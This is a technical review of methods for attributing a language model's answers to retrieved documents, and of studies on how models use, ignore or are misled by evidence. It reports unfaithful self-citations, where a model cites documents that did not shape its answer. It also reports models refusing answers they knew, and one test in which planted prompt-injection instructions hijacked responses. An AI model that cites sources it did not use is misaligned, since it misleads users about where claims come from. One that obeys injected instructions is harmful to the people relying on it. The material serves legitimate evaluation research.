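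Researchers often use an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to check whether a retrieved document supports an answer. It receives a document and a sentence from the answer but no information about how the sentence was generated, so it cannot measure the document's influence on the sentence. It can also miss support when a sentence combines facts from two documents, because neither document entails the sentence alone.

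Self-citation, where the prompt asks the model to add document numbers to its answer, takes less compute. The model generates these numbers like the rest of the answer, so it can cite a document that doesn't support what it wrote. Even a document that does support the answer may not have influenced it, because, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, a model can answer from parametric knowledge and then cite a document that happens to agree.

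Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an instruction-tuned model with three search agents trained from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents added unfaithful citations about as often as the original model, and one slightly more often. This is unsurprising, because rewarding only the answer does not train the model to cite the document it used.

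Models may also leave citations out. Qi and colleagues found that, when prompted to cite, Zephyr 7B Beta gave no citation for 54.5% of its sentences and LLaMA 2 7B Chat gave none for 62.4%. Both models are old and small, and developers have since trained some models specifically to cite.

### How MIRAGE produces citations

MIRAGE applies PECoRe's two steps with all the retrieved documents as the context. The first step selects the answer tokens that depend on the documents, and the second traces each one to context tokens by contrastive gradient norm. MIRAGE then keeps the highest-scoring context tokens and looks up which documents they came from. Each sentence of the answer cites every document linked to any of its selected answer tokens.

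The threshold in the first step can be uncalibrated, at one standard deviation above the mean score in the answer, or calibrated, at the fixed value that best agrees with human annotations on a separate set of examples. To choose which context tokens to cite, Qi and colleagues kept either the top three or the top 5%.

The "top 5%" probably refers to the range of scores, not the number of tokens. If it referred to the number of tokens, the setting would select 50 tokens from a 1,000-token context, including the top three, so it could only add citations. But in one of the tests below, the 5% setting found slightly less of the supporting evidence than the top three did, and in both models its citations were more precise. This setting is worth checking in the published code before reimplementing the method.

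MIRAGE needs two forward passes per answer, plus one backward pass for each selected token. If it selects 25 tokens in a long answer, it needs 2 forward and 25 backward passes, regardless of the number of documents. It also requires access to the model's weights.

### Agreement with people and with an entailment model

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had judged whether each retrieved document supported the answer. The researchers kept only examples where the original model reproduced its answer when given the documents, which left 1,144 for testing and 142 for calibration.

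Uncalibrated MIRAGE matched the annotators' judgments in 83.4% of cases and calibrated MIRAGE in 86.7%. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, matched them in 84.2% after machine translation into English. Without translation, its agreement was only 68.0% on average and 33.8% in Bengali. Each average has a standard error of at least one percentage point, so MIRAGE and the entailment model with translation performed about equally well, but MIRAGE needs neither a second large model nor a translation system.

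Because the annotators judged support, the test measures plausibility, and a faithful method would lose a point whenever the model ignored a supporting document.

The second test used ELI5, a set of questions from an internet forum that call for explanations several sentences long. Zephyr and LLaMA 2 wrote answers with citations, using five documents per question. The researchers then removed the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. They had no human annotations for these answers, so they used TRUE to evaluate the citations.

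| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the improvement is in recall. A sentence without a citation scores zero, which penalises self-citation heavily because the models omitted many citations. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE's citations were considerably less precise than self-citation's, and its F1 score with the top three tokens was 25.1, slightly below self-citation's.

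Entailment models are a questionable standard for evaluating these citations. In one answer, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the third document, entering the code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. Self-citation and the entailment model TRUE both linked the sentence to this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, because the document describes how to stop an alarm rather than prevent one, and TRUE's match seems to result from the shared vocabulary.

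The document does not support the sentence, but it may well have influenced it. The wording is so similar that Zephyr could easily have based the sentence on the document and got the content wrong, in which case a faithful method should have cited the document. The uncalibrated threshold depends on the scores of the other tokens in the answer, so it might also have hidden the link. One could test for influence by deleting the document and checking whether the sentence becomes less probable, but the paper does not report such a test.

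### Scoring documents by deletion

The simplest ablation method is leave-one-out. For a response R and a set of documents D, the score of document i is

score(i) = log P(R | D) − log P(R | D without i)

This takes one forward pass with all the documents and one more for each deletion. The deleted pieces can also be paragraphs or sentences. To explain a single sentence of the answer, the analyst uses that sentence as R and forces the answer text before it. As in any forced decoding, the earlier text may already reveal the fact in question and make every document look unimportant.

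ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, keeps or removes each piece of the context at random with equal probability, records the probability p of the original response, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], from the pieces that were present. Each piece's weight in the linear model is its score.

The next table shows four invented ablations of three documents.

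| Documents kept | Probability of the response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| C | 0.12 | −2 |

Adding B to C raises the log-odds of the response by 1, and adding A to C raises them by 3. A starting value of −2 with weights of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C reproduces all four rows. Document A therefore multiplies the odds by about 20, and C has no effect.

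Real results never fit this neatly, and a context may have more sentences than there are ablations. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test faithfulness in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less probable the response becomes without the k highest-scoring pieces of the context. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they use new random ablations and add up the scores of the pieces that remain in each one. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A method can do well on the first test by finding the most important pieces, but a high LDS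 also requires it to predict the effects of removing arbitrary combinations of pieces.

The ContextCite paper reports both tests on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradient norms, average attention weights and text similarity. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. Like other deletion tests, these favour methods that work by deletion. For example, no method can beat leave-one-out when the test deletes one piece, because leave-one-out gives its top score to the piece whose removal hurts most.

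A test with planted text avoids some of this circularity because the cause of the response is known in advance. The researchers added instructions to the context that were designed to take over the model's response, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases. However, an instruction that takes over a response is probably easier to find than a fact that contributes to one sentence.

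### Making ablation cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out with four shortcuts:

- **Caching** reuses intermediate results for the text before the deleted piece, because later deletions cannot affect them. In theory this halves the computation. In practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.
- **Hierarchical attribution** deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the most influential ones. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out takes 101 passes. Keeping the best two paragraphs reduces this to about 32, many of them on a much shorter text.
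- **Proxy models** are smaller models from the same family that score the large model's response.
- **Pruning** uses the small model to discard unimportant pieces, then scores the remaining ones with the large model.

Tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, supported the assumptions behind these shortcuts. The score of a deleted paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast.

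The faithfulness test checked how well each method recovered the pieces with unusually high leave-one-out scores in the large model. With the same amount of compute, AttriBoT did better than ContextCite, attention, gradients and text similarity on all three datasets. This is a fair test of an approximation to leave-one-out, but it cannot show whether leave-one-out itself is right. A small proxy model may also not have learned a fact that the large model has, and would then depend on a document that the large model could answer without. An average correlation can hide this problem.

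*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which moves most of the computation into a training phase. A document's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each attention head. AT2 learns one weight per head by ablating parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitting the weights to the results. This gives large weights to heads that attend to the relevant facts and small weights to heads whose attention has little to do with the output.

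Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 statements at 32 ablations each. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example, like ContextCite's, measured by LDS and by the drop after deleting the top five pieces. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested, so one round of training may serve several applications.

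Both approaches need more than the text of the answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which is designed to work with text alone. It deletes part of the context, has the model answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. It starts with large units such as paragraphs or sentences and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. It can score units by deleting them one at a time (leave-one-out) or by using modified versions of the established methods LIME and SHAP, which delete several units together.

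To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the text, and calculated the area under the curve of the resulting change in output. All versions of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP, an existing method for long inputs, in seven of eight dataset-model combinations. For Llama-3-8B on questions about short passages, the areas were 54.9 to 57.0 for MExGen and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP.

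In another experiment, models ranked parts of the context by importance to their own summaries. DeepSeek-V3's ranking scored 13.5 on one set of news articles, close to MExGen's 13.5 to 14.1, but fell further behind on another set, with 10.5 against 12.3 to 12.7. A large model can therefore be fairly accurate about which sources it used, though this experiment covered only summaries.

Text similarity is an imperfect substitute for probability. In one experiment, the correlation between their rankings of the parts of the context was at most 0.58. Even so, when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of a few summaries, 57% thought the one based on text similarity better explained the model's behaviour, and 35% thought the one based on log-probability did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them performed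 best across different deletion tests.

### An error guarantee for leave-one-out

None of these shortcuts comes with a limit on the error in its scores. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove such a limit under an assumption about the model. They give each piece of context a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked) instead of deleting it.

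The gradient at 0 gives the effect of turning each dial slightly. It would also predict the effect of deleting a piece entirely if the effect grew at a constant rate, but the rate usually changes, so the prediction needs corrections. Calculating every correction is infeasible because their number grows very quickly with the number of pieces. A "sketch" instead changes all the dials together in a random direction and records how the gradient changes. Averaging over many random directions gives an estimate of each piece's own correction. The algorithm then deletes the pieces with the least certain estimates, one at a time, to get their exact scores.

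The assumption, called stability, is that the higher-order corrections shrink quickly. If it holds, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using on the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε

calls to the model. This number does not depend on the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of call can do better by more than a constant factor.

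With the constants used in the proof, reaching an error of 1/16, on a scale set by the stability assumption, takes about 19,500 calls. Deleting each piece in turn would take less computation for any context with fewer pieces than that. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it calculates gradients and higher-order terms. The constants are probably pessimistic, but experiments are needed to show by how much.

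The only experiment so far used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short passages, one of which said what colour a coating turns when heated. The researchers deleted that passage to get its exact score and estimated the scores of the 11 irrelevant passages. Over the four orders they examined, the corrections shrank as the assumption requires, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier kind of sketch. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and say that deleting all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

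### When two documents contain the same fact

Leave-one-out can fail completely when the evidence is duplicated. Suppose documents A and B both contain the date in the answer, and the response has these log-odds:

| Documents kept | Log-odds of the response |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 |
| A only | 2.8 |
| B only | 2.8 |
| Neither | −3.0 |

Removing either document alone lowers the log-odds by only 0.2, so both appear unimportant, but removing both lowers them by 6.0. The exact leave-one-out scores are therefore misleading. AttriBoT and the sketching method aim to reproduce these scores, so making them faster or more accurate would not solve the problem.

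ContextCite handles this case better because its random ablations sometimes remove both documents. In this example, A adds 0.2 when B is present and 5.8 when B is absent. A linear model fitted to all four rows, without the LASSO penalty, gives A the average, 3.0, and B the same. It fits poorly, predicting log-odds of 4.4 with both documents and 1.4 with only one, but it still identifies both as important. With five copies of the fact, though, a copy would make a large difference only when the other four were absent, which happens in one of 16 random ablations.

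MIRAGE's first step removes all documents at once, so copies of the same information within the context cannot mask each other's effect in this step. Its second step uses gradients, which may be small for every copy if the model already gives the answer a probability close to 1. MIRAGE can still select the copies if they score higher than other tokens, because its cut-off is relative.

Duplicated facts are common in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied long documents with text, tables and charts. For 41 to 56% of the items tested, masking the passage marked as the correct source left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy of the fact changed it. Random masks of the same size changed only 3.7 to 10.1% of answers. Search systems make the problem worse because they are designed to return passages that match the same question. When a fact appeared on more than one page, the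 top five search results included both the marked page and another page containing the fact for half the questions.

An analyst can reduce the problem by grouping passages that contain the same fact and deleting each group together. If removing all the documents at once has a large effect but every individual score is small, the documents are probably redundant.

Parametric knowledge acts like another copy of the fact, but the analyst cannot delete it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can distinguish claims based on the context from claims based on memory, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim of one kind above a randomly chosen claim of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. A token-level contrast did clearly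 better than both.

ContextCite scored 0.507 on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, even with 64 ablations per claim. This is consistent with its good results on LDS, which measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing documents. If the model can fall back on memory, the correct prediction is that removing them has very little effect. *Cited but Unused* reasonably concludes that measuring the effect of deletion is different from identifying where a claim came from.

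### One response or a choice between two

The ablation methods usually explain the probability of a single response under different contexts. MIRAGE also contrasts two outputs, to explain why the model wrote a particular token instead of the one that would have been most likely without the documents.

Suppose a model answers "1987" but would have written "1978" without the retrieved documents. One document contains a list of dates that makes any year more probable, and another gives 1987 as the opening date. Leave-one-out may give both documents a high score. With "1978" as the foil, the list should score close to zero because it makes both years more probable. MIRAGE may not remove the list's influence completely, since it uses the difference between probabilities rather than logits.

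An analyst can easily add a foil to most ablation methods. For leave-one-out, each run scores both complete answers, and the explanation uses the difference between their log-probabilities. For ContextCite, the linear model can predict this difference instead of the log-odds of one response. Subtracting two separate ContextCite explanations would not give exactly the same result, because LASSO may set different weights to zero in each. AT2 is harder to adapt because attention weights are the same for the target and the foil.

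### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on access to the model, the length of the context, and whether the analyst needs to identify documents, sentences or words.

| Situation | Suitable method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| An API that returns only text | MExGen | A new answer for each altered context |
| Probabilities available, a few documents | Leave-one-out, with copies grouped | One pass per group, plus one |
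| Probabilities available, hundreds of sentences | ContextCite | 32 to 256 passes |
| Open weights, a very large model | AttriBoT | Often a small fraction of leave-one-out |
| Open weights, thousands of answers | AT2 | About 64,000 passes for training, then less than one per answer |
| Open weights, links between individual words | MIRAGE | 2 forward passes, 1 backward per selected token |

With five documents, leave-one-out takes six passes, and more elaborate methods are unlikely to save much computation. *Attributing Response to Context* points out that ContextCite uses a fixed number of passes, so it saves computation only when the context has more sentences than that. The paper's own method deletes one sentence at a time. It picked the annotated source sentence more often than MIRAGE, ContextCite and ALTI-Logit did, by about 10.7% on average. But the annotated sentence is the one that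 supports the answer, so the comparison is most relevant to someone looking for supporting evidence.

Documents or paragraphs are a sensible starting point even when the analyst eventually needs individual words, because deleting a paragraph usually leaves natural text, while deleting a word often does not. Once a document stands out, the analyst can delete it and any copies, let the model answer again, and read the document to check that it supports the original sentence.

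## What the comparisons show about models' use of evidence

When a model answers the same question without evidence and then with it, it can be right both times, be wrong both times, correct a wrong answer because of the evidence, or be misled by the evidence into giving up a right one. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes. The table shows two invented systems that each answered 100 questions.

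| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60 | 45 |
| Corrected by the evidence | 20 | 35 |
| Misled by the evidence | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy without evidence | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with evidence | 80% | 80% |

The evidence affected the two systems differently, even though it raised accuracy by 20 points for both. It changed the result on 50 questions for system B and on only 20 for system A. System B's developer needs to find out why 15 answers became wrong, while system A's developer needs to know why 20 stayed wrong.

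Something similar happens with real models. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 500 quiz questions to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, first without documents and then with documents that supported the right answer. Their published counts imply the following split, averaged over two instructions and three document orders.

| Outcome | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 58% | 46% |
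| Right only with documents | 23% | 35% |
| Right only without documents | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong both times | 9% | 13% |

With documents, both models answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Without them, Llama answered 68% correctly and Qwen 52%, so the documents improved Qwen's accuracy more. These figures don't fairly compare what the two models know, because the questions came from a pool that researchers had earlier selected using Llama. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring compared strings of text.

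A few answers will change by chance even if the input stays the same. To measure this, *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B twice on identical prompts. The wording differed in about 12% of 147 pairs, but only one pair differed in whether the answer was right. In an earlier version of the study, 14 answers were right only in the clean run and one only in the control, which was supposed to have the same input. A reviewer found this too lopsided to be chance, and the cause turned out to be a programming error that had falsified passages in the control as well.

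### Instructions

Fasolino's model received three retrieved passages per question and was told to answer only from them or else reply "Not enough information". The 147 runs per condition covered 37 different questions, mostly about well-known people and places.

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

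The model was about six points more accurate without passages than with the retrieved ones. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Its answers to eight questions went from right to wrong this way, all where the search had missed the relevant text. The overall difference is only nine runs, equivalent to about three questions, so the passages must have corrected several other answers.

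Fasolino points out that the conditions were not strictly matched. A model without passages cannot follow an instruction to answer only from passages, so in that condition it was instructed to use its own knowledge. The six-point difference therefore reflects a change in instructions as well as evidence. A matched test would let the model use its own knowledge in every condition.

The zero in the last row also depends on the instruction. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to 1,000 questions without restricting the models to that text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96.1% correctly with the added text and 96.0% without it. GPT-5.5 is much stronger than Fasolino's model, but that model could also have answered most of its questions correctly if its instructions had allowed it to. Withholding answers in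 this way would be right for a system that answers questions about a company's own policies.

Zhou and colleagues varied the instruction given to 15 systems. They tested each system on questions it had answered correctly without documents. They changed one statement in the supporting document so that it gave a wrong answer of the same type, as if a text said that an institute was founded in Southbridge instead of Northbridge. One instruction was to prefer the system's own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The other was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The table shows how often systems switched to the planted answer on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

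| Systems | Told to prefer own knowledge | Told to follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| Average of seven commercial and other API models | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Average of four search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Across the three question sets, the instruction to follow the documents raised the average by 10.9 to 13.5 points. An increase is unsurprising, because a model that repeats a mistaken document under this instruction is doing as it was told. More surprisingly, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer only a fifth of the time, so the instruction evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow the documents.

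The stricter instruction had no measurable benefit when the documents were sound. Accuracy with unaltered documents changed by half a point or less in each of the three groups. In the separate test of 500 questions, the instruction made Llama adopt the planted answer 14.0 points more often and Qwen 9.7 points more often. The share of wrong answers corrected by sound documents changed by −2.1 and +0.1 points, both within the margin of error. These were quiz questions, however, and the instruction might help more with facts a model has never seen.

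Llama and Qwen adopted the planted answer on 23 to 38% of questions in the main experiment and on 50 to 65% in the separate one, which used other questions, compressed versions of the models and a different arrangement of the documents. The instruction had a similar effect in both, roughly 10 to 14 points. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would repeat false information in practice, but differences between conditions within one test are more dependable.

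### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

A model should be harder to sway on a subject that its training data covered well. Du and colleagues tested this with susceptibility, the average persuasion score of many contexts. It also equals

H(answer) − average of H(answer given the context)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is zero if the context never matters, and it reaches its maximum, H(answer), if the context fully determines the answer.

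Suppose half of the contexts say that someone was born in Paris and half say Lyon. If the model has no information about the person, it might give the city in the context a probability of 95%, which makes the susceptibility 0.49 nats. For a celebrity from Paris, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 98% when the context says Paris and 80% when it says Lyon, which makes the susceptibility only 0.05 nats.

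For each kind of question, such as one about a country's capital, Du and colleagues used 50 real names and 50 invented ones. In the one model they examined in detail, susceptibility was lower for names that appeared more often in the training data and for names with more connections in a database of facts.

The wording and content of the context also affected how persuasive it was. In all six models tested, contexts that mentioned the person or place the question was about were more persuasive than others for at least 95% of the kinds of open question. For yes–no questions, assertive contexts ("Definitely, the capital is...") were more persuasive than plain ones. The models are now old and were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may be different in current systems.

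A model may switch to a planted answer even on a question it has just answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues counted planted answers only on such questions, and some systems switched about half the time. But a single correct answer may be a lucky guess or something the model recalls unreliably. Asking each question several times without documents would show whether the switches occur mainly where the model was unsure.

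### Position and length

Two of the recent studies seem to disagree about which part of a context matters most. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article in English, Spanish or Danish, followed by the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. Their method, CoPE, splits each answer into single statements and uses an entailment model to decide which follow from the context. The answers covered the first quarter of the context most and the last quarter least. Wikipedia's practice of putting important facts first does not explain this pattern, since shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed the results by only about five per cent.

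Zhou and colleagues found that a planted answer had the most influence at the end of a passage. When they told systems to follow the documents, the planted answer succeeded on average 37.0% of the time at the end of the TriviaQA passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The average order was the same for the other two question sets, though individual systems did not always follow it. In a follow-up that tested two models and included margins of error, the end had a clear advantage only when the models were told to follow the documents.

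The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. An overview of a topic requires choosing which facts to include, and a model that works through the context in order and stops partway will omit the later sentences. A quiz question requires finding one particular statement, wherever it is. An analyst should therefore test the effect of position on the task the system will be used for.

The effect of length is harder to pin down. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared answers given with no evidence, with the essential passages alone, with retrieved passages, and with the whole context. The proportion of the possible benefit that a model gets from a retrieved or whole context is

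(score with this context − score without evidence) / (score with the essential passages alone − score without evidence)

On artificial texts, this proportion fell steeply as the context grew. For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, it was 98% at about 4,000 tokens, 62% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 15% at 32,000. When a search supplied only the relevant passages, the model got almost the full benefit at every length.

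These results are what one would expect if the software had passed only about the last 5,000 tokens of each text to the model, though Xia interprets them as a failure to find and use evidence in long texts. Multiplying each proportion by the length of the text gives about 5,000 tokens for texts of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the longest texts, the model got the full benefit when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, half the benefit when it was in the tenth before that, and none when it was earlier.

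Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens in the main experiments, so this explanation is unconfirmed. However, the other two models show a similar pattern, and models from different companies are unlikely to share exactly the same weakness. An analyst should check how many tokens a model processed before concluding that it failed to use the evidence.

On HotpotQA's multi-page questions, the whole context worked better than retrieved passages. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

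| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Three retrieved passages | 0.56 |
| Sixteen retrieved passages | 0.62 |
| Whole context | 0.69 |
| Essential passages alone | 0.80 |

Three retrieved passages often lack a fact that the answer requires, so this shortfall is a fault in the search, not in how the model reads. The gap between the model's results with the whole context and with only the essential passages is better evidence of a reading problem, because the model received the necessary facts in both conditions. The same pattern held for all five models Xia tested.

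### Training

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can greatly change how the model responds to unhelpful documents. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared Google's open model Gemma3-27B before and after this training. They sorted TriviaQA questions by whether the model could answer them without documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model was given one document.

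| Document | Known, before tuning | Known, after tuning | Unknown, before tuning | Unknown, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 90.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 |
| Similar topic, no answer | 79.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| Random | 89.4 | 1.7 | 15.6 | 0 |

With a random document, the tuned model declined to answer 97.6% of the questions it could answer without one. Fasolino's model also declined to answer such questions when its instructions restricted it to the passages. If Yeh and Li's prompt contained a similar instruction, the tuned model may just have been better at following it. Tuning also improved the model's use of relevant documents on questions it could not answer without them, so it did not just make the model more cautious.

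Before tuning, the model answered about 15% of the "unknown" questions correctly even when given a random document, so testing a model without documents is an imperfect measure of what it knows.

Yeh and Li also compared the model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt. Relevant documents changed these vectors only slightly, so Yeh and Li conclude that such documents mainly confirm what the model already knows. The results in the table suggest otherwise, because the tuned model correctly answered 65% of the unknown questions when given a relevant document, and these are by definition questions the model got wrong without one. A small change in a vector can evidently accompany a large change in the answer.

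Training a system to search may make it rely more on what it retrieves. Zhou and colleagues tested four search agents trained through reinforcement learning to answer questions from search results. These agents adopted planted answers more often than the other groups did, even when told to prefer their own knowledge. However, they also differed from the other systems in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

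Training a model to resist false information can make it worse at using true information. Sun and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions: one with no added text, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text. The hints took forms such as a forum reply, a search result or a note from an answer key. Misleading hints overturned 10.5% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 12.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 24.6%, so resistance can change a lot from one version to the next.

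They then trained two small models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model favour one response over another. One version of the training used only questions with misleading hints, and another used all four kinds of question equally. The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's percentage of correct answers.

| Training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
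| None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| All four kinds of question | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 |

Both versions of the training made the model about equally resistant to misleading hints. But after training on misleading hints alone, it did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. If it had only learned to ignore hints, its accuracy would have stayed near 71%. It seems to have learned that hints are usually wrong, and to avoid whatever answer they suggest. A test that used only misleading hints would not have shown this difference between the two versions. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, the other model, whose accuracy with correct hints fell from 98.1% to 95.4%.

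### When following the evidence is a good thing

Whether a model relies too much on its documents depends on how often they are wrong. The 500-question test by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough estimate for Llama. With sound documents, Llama gained 23 points through corrections and lost 10, a net gain of about 13. With altered documents, it lost about 39 points by switching to the planted answer. On those figures, adding documents would help Llama only if fewer than about a quarter of them were false.

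For Qwen, the gain is about 29 points and the loss about 31, so documents would help as long as fewer than about half were false. Qwen could benefit from less reliable documents mainly because it had fewer right answers to lose. Both limits are probably too high, because the calculation ignores other mistakes that altered documents may have caused. If a model can answer almost nothing about a subject correctly on its own, even poor documents may improve its accuracy, although a confident false answer can do more harm than "I don't know".

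A count of lost answers can also combine answers that repeat false evidence with refusals to answer. Fasolino altered names and numbers in the retrieved passages, or inserted a "not" or "never". The model lost 35.7% of its previously right answers with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. But with three altered passages, the false detail appeared in only 15.2% of all answers and the model declined to answer in 62.9%, so many of the losses were refusals rather than false statements.

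Of the answers that repeated a false detail, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer, so a refusal does not show that the model rejected the false information. The model repeated false names and numbers in about 15% of answers but inserted negations in only 1%.

Long answers can also vary in how much they draw on the context. In the study by Tao and colleagues, about 70 to 75% of the statements in English answers followed from the context for most models, compared with about 55% for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3 235B. A later summary by Tao and colleagues gives a range of about 50 to 76% across models and languages.

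These figures count statements that follow from the context, whether or not the context caused them. Tao and colleagues also partly separated support from influence by swapping people and places in the context so that its statements became false. The share of statements that followed from the context fell from 72 to 69% for GPT-4o, from 76 to 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50 to 46% for o3. The models could hardly have learned these false statements in training, so most of this content probably came from the context.

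A model can add statements from outside the context without having neglected it, since a request to "tell me about" a topic does not forbid other facts. The share of statements taken from the context also depends on the length of the answer. If one model writes 20 statements and takes 15 from the context, its share is 75%. If another writes 40 and takes 22, its share is only 55%, although it has used more of the context. Tao and colleagues suggest that longer answers partly explain the low figures for reasoning models. Analysts should therefore also report how many of the facts in the context appear in the answer.

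### Neglect, prior knowledge or redundancy

If removing a passage barely changes a model's answer, the model may have failed to use the passage, learned the answer in training, or taken the same fact from elsewhere in the context. An analyst can distinguish these explanations by asking the same question under five conditions. The table shows whether the answer should be right in each.

| Explanation | No evidence | Essential passage alone | Full context | One passage removed | All copies of the fact removed |
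|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Prior knowledge | right | right | right | right | right |
| Redundancy | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

None of the four studies in this comparison used all five conditions. Xia's design comes closest, because it includes answers given without evidence and answers given with only the essential passages. Xia's results also show why prior knowledge needs separate treatment. Xia divided 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and in 9 or 10 of them, depending on the model, the essential passages brought no improvement. The questions in these groups asked for comparisons, and the three main models already had average F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.78 on them without evidence. Including these groups in the overall average would have made the models look less able to use evidence than they were.

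As in other tests that remove context, the analyst should use one instruction that suits all five conditions and allows the model to use its own knowledge, and should replace each removed passage with irrelevant text of the same length. The analyst should also repeat each condition a few times to see how many answers change by chance, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

A model that answers correctly in all five conditions may or may not have read the passage. If editing the fact does not change its answer, the model may have missed the edited statement, or its prior knowledge may have overridden it. The analyst can distinguish these cases by replacing the person or place with an invented one in both the question and the passage. The model has no prior knowledge of the invented person or place, so if it still fails to give the answer in the passage, it has probably missed the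 statement.
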